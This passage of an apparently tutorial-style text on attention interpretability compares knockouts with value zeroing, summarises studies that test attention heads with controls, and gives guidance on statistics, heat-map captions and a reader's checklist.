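Khan and colleagues blocked attention to find out why their model often picks an answer option by its name when the description doesn't fit. They swapped the option names in 320 questions, and the model followed the name in 66.9% of them. Blocking attention from each option's marker to its name in layers 14 to 17 lowered this to 16.2%, while accuracy with the original names stayed at about 90%. Blocking attention to the question, the text or the other options in any four neighbouring layers changed how often the model followed the name by at most 5.9 points.

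The attention weights alone would not have identified the heads responsible. Across the model's 448 heads, the correlation between a head's attention to the name and the effect of disabling that head was 0.01. The correlation was 0.73 across groups of four layers, but there are only 13 groups and they overlap.

Knockouts also have limits. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) warns that they are reliable only on examples that the unmodified model answers correctly. According to *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), a knockout's effect depends on the prompt and on the layers chosen. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) points out that blocking one position's attention to a question doesn't cut off all access to it, because punctuation and other tokens after the question can attend to it and pass its content on.

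### Why blocking and zeroing differ

Instead of blocking a position, an experimenter can set its value vector to zero. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced this method, called value zeroing, because deleting a token from the input changes the attention weights that the experimenter wants to study. Value zeroing leaves all queries, keys and weights in that layer as they were. For a head with output $o_i$, the results of zeroing and blocking position $j$ are

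$$o_i^{\text{zero}}=o_i-\alpha_{ij}v_j,\qquad o_i^{\text{block}}=\frac{o_i-\alpha_{ij}v_j}{1-\alpha_{ij}}$$

Blocking a position and zeroing it both remove its contribution, but blocking also scales up the contributions of the other positions. Blocking the comma, which has a weight of 0.08, increases them by only 9%, so the two methods give nearly the same result. Blocking BOS multiplies them by 3.3, as in the eviction example. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes $1-\alpha_{ij}$, with the sink as position $j$, as a gate on the other tokens. Blocking the sink raises this gate to 1, while zeroing leaves it unchanged.

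Zeroing is the cleaner test of what a sink contributes. To measure what a whole attention layer contributes, *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) blocks attention to every token except the first and the current one. The heads then keep their sink, and the model stays closer to its normal state.

Blocking a sink doesn't necessarily do more harm than zeroing it. Zheng and colleagues tried three interventions on their robot model's BOS token and measured the change in the planned actions on a normalised scale.

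| Intervention on BOS | Median change in the actions |
|---|---|
| Set its value vector to zero | 0.238 |
| Block attention to it | 0.036 |
| Replace its value vector with one from another scene | 0.003 |

Zeroing had by far the largest effect. Replacing the BOS vector with one from a different scene worked almost as well as keeping the original, which rules out that BOS stores information about the scene, as zeroing alone could have suggested. The model depends on BOS supplying a vector, but that vector is nearly the same every time.

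A large effect isn't necessarily harmful. Zeroing the BOS value raised the robot's successes from 107 to 140 out of 250 attempts. In a second run, the gain was 6 percentage points instead of 13 and was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

### A published test from start to finish

Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, started from attention patterns and then tested them with knockouts. They asked models questions such as which of two equally experienced presenters a festival should choose for a talk on Feng Shui. The options were a Chinese person, a Caucasian American, or either. They used 847 pairs of prompts. In the matched prompt of each pair, one of the two people belonged to the culture associated with the topic, and the mismatched prompt changed only that person, to someone from an unrelated culture.

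They measured how strongly a model leans towards "either":

$$S=\ln\frac{P(\text{either})}{P(\text{first person})+P(\text{second person})}$$

The difference in $S$ between the two prompts is the effect of having the related person among the options. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, this difference averaged 3.45, so the odds of answering "either" were about 31 times lower in the matched prompts.

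To find candidate heads, Floro and Benedetto measured the attention from each person to the topic, merging tokens by Clark and colleagues' rule. A simple classifier then selected two or three heads per model whose weights best distinguished matched from mismatched prompts. They blocked attention from the related person to the topic in those heads only. As a control, they blocked attention from the unrelated person.

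| Chat model | Size of the effect | Related person blocked | Unrelated person blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.45 | −23.5% | +5.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.95 | −13.2% | +5.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | −16.4% | +5.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.91 | −12.3% | +5.3% |

They also repeated the knockout with random heads from the same layers, 100 times per model. The average change was within 0.2% of zero, and none of the 400 trials matched the effect of knocking out the selected heads.

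This is good evidence that attention in these heads matters, but it accounts for less than a quarter of the effect in any model. Floro and Benedetto regard their figures as a lower bound, because later layers can partly compensate for a blocked connection. They also acknowledge some circularity, since they selected and tested the heads on the same distinction. The controls reduce this concern, as do the results from versions of the models without chat training, where the same heads mattered and the effect fell by 9% to 17%.

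### Finishing the example

In the row for "fraud", the comma has 0.08 and the two pieces of "resigned" have 0.09 together. Suppose the author runs the same head on 50 matched sentences with the same structure, each with a verb of two pieces. The last word gives the comma 0.07 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and gives the verb 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.015. The distances from the averages are

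$$\frac{0.08-0.07}{0.02}=0.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.09-0.03}{0.015}=4$$

The comma's weight is ordinary and the verb's is not, although the two cells are almost the same shade.

The matched verbs must also have two pieces. If they were single tokens averaging 0.03, two pieces with that weight each would total 0.06, and 0.09 would be only 1 to 1.4 standard deviations above that total.

A general rise in the head's activity on this sentence can't explain the verb's extra weight. If the head gave BOS less attention than usual, all the other cells would tend to rise by the same factor, but the verb has three times its usual weight and the comma only 1.14 times.

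Attention weights can't fall below zero and often have a few large values, so a weight four standard deviations above the mean may be much less rare than it would be in a normal distribution. The only guarantee for a distribution of any shape is that at most 1 case in 17 lies that far above the mean. Ranking the sentences is a simpler check. If none of the 50 matched sentences reaches 0.09, this sentence is the highest of 51, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

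That figure assumes that the author chose the head in advance. Someone who searched all 144 heads of GPT-2 small would expect to find about three that give this verb the highest of the 51 weights by chance. Choosing the head on some sentences and testing it on others avoids this problem. Khan and colleagues, for example, selected heads and layers on two sets of questions and tested them on two different sets.

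The author may now claim that, in this head, "fraud" attends to "resigned" about three times as much as the last word of a matched sentence attends to its verb. The result doesn't show that the comma has no effect. It also doesn't show whether "resigned" or "fraud" is responsible for the difference. Testing that requires more sentences that change one word at a time.

Any claim that the model uses the resignation needs an intervention. The author could block attention from "fraud" to both pieces of "resigned" in this head and measure the change in the model's assessment of the news item, over many similar sentences. As controls, the author could block "minister" instead, which has a similar weight of 0.06, and repeat the test in random heads of the same layer. If the assessment changes no more than in the controls, the author can report only the attention weight. The model might still use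 the resignation by another route, since the comma and "citing" can also pass it on.

### The caption

A weak caption for this figure would be: "Attention heat map. When the model reads 'fraud', it focuses on the resignation and pauses at the comma." It presents one head as the whole model and an ordinary comma as a finding, and it omits the 0.70 on BOS. A sound caption is longer:

> This heat map shows attention weights from "fraud" to each word in the sentence under review, in layer 9, head 4 of [model and version]. We chose the head beforehand on other sentences. The colour scale is linear from 0 to 0.10 and excludes the BOS column (0.70), which is hatched. We did not rescale the other weights. The weight for "resigned" is the sum of the weights for its two tokens. The verb's weight (0.09) is high compared with 50 matched sentences (mean 0.03, standard deviation 0.015), and the comma's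 (0.08) is ordinary (mean 0.07, standard deviation 0.02). We have not tested whether the model's output depends on these weights.

A caption for a token-by-position heat map should include:

- the model and its version, and whether the software added a BOS token
- the layer and head, or how the author averaged over them
- the quantity that the colour represents, such as attention weight or contribution
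- any hidden tokens, the weight they had, and whether the author rescaled the rest
- the rule for merging the pieces of words
- the colour scale, including its limits and whether it is the same for all rows and heads
- the number of texts behind the figure and behind any baseline
- how the author chose the example

The last item matters because attention figures often show cherry-picked examples, as Rogers and colleagues note. An author who shows the clearest of 200 maps can say so in the caption.

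A good caption can be short if the nearby text supplies the rest. In one caption, Zheng and colleagues give the layer, the averaging over heads and the grouping of the columns, and add that "the color scale stops at the brightest action-key entry". A reader can infer that the values in a column such as BOS may be much larger than they look. The caption omits the model's name and the number of inputs, so it wouldn't be enough if someone copied the figure into a presentation.

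### A checklist for readers

A reader who has only the figure and its caption can still check a good deal:

1. If the cells contain numbers, add up a row. If an attention row doesn't sum to about 1, the figure omits something.
2. Cover the first column, the special tokens and the punctuation. See how much of the pattern is left.
3. Look for neighbouring cells that are pieces of one word, and add their weights before comparing them with other words.
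4. Divide 1 by the number of tokens in the row. Weights near this even share need no explanation.
5. Check whether the cells being compared have the same colour scale.
6. In highlighted text, allow for the length of the words. Schuff and colleagues found that it affects how important a word looks.
7. Imagine an unrelated sentence with the same punctuation. If its map would probably look similar, the caption needs a baseline.
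8. Look at the caption's verbs. "Attends to" describes the weights, but "uses", "relies on" and "ignores" need an intervention with a control.
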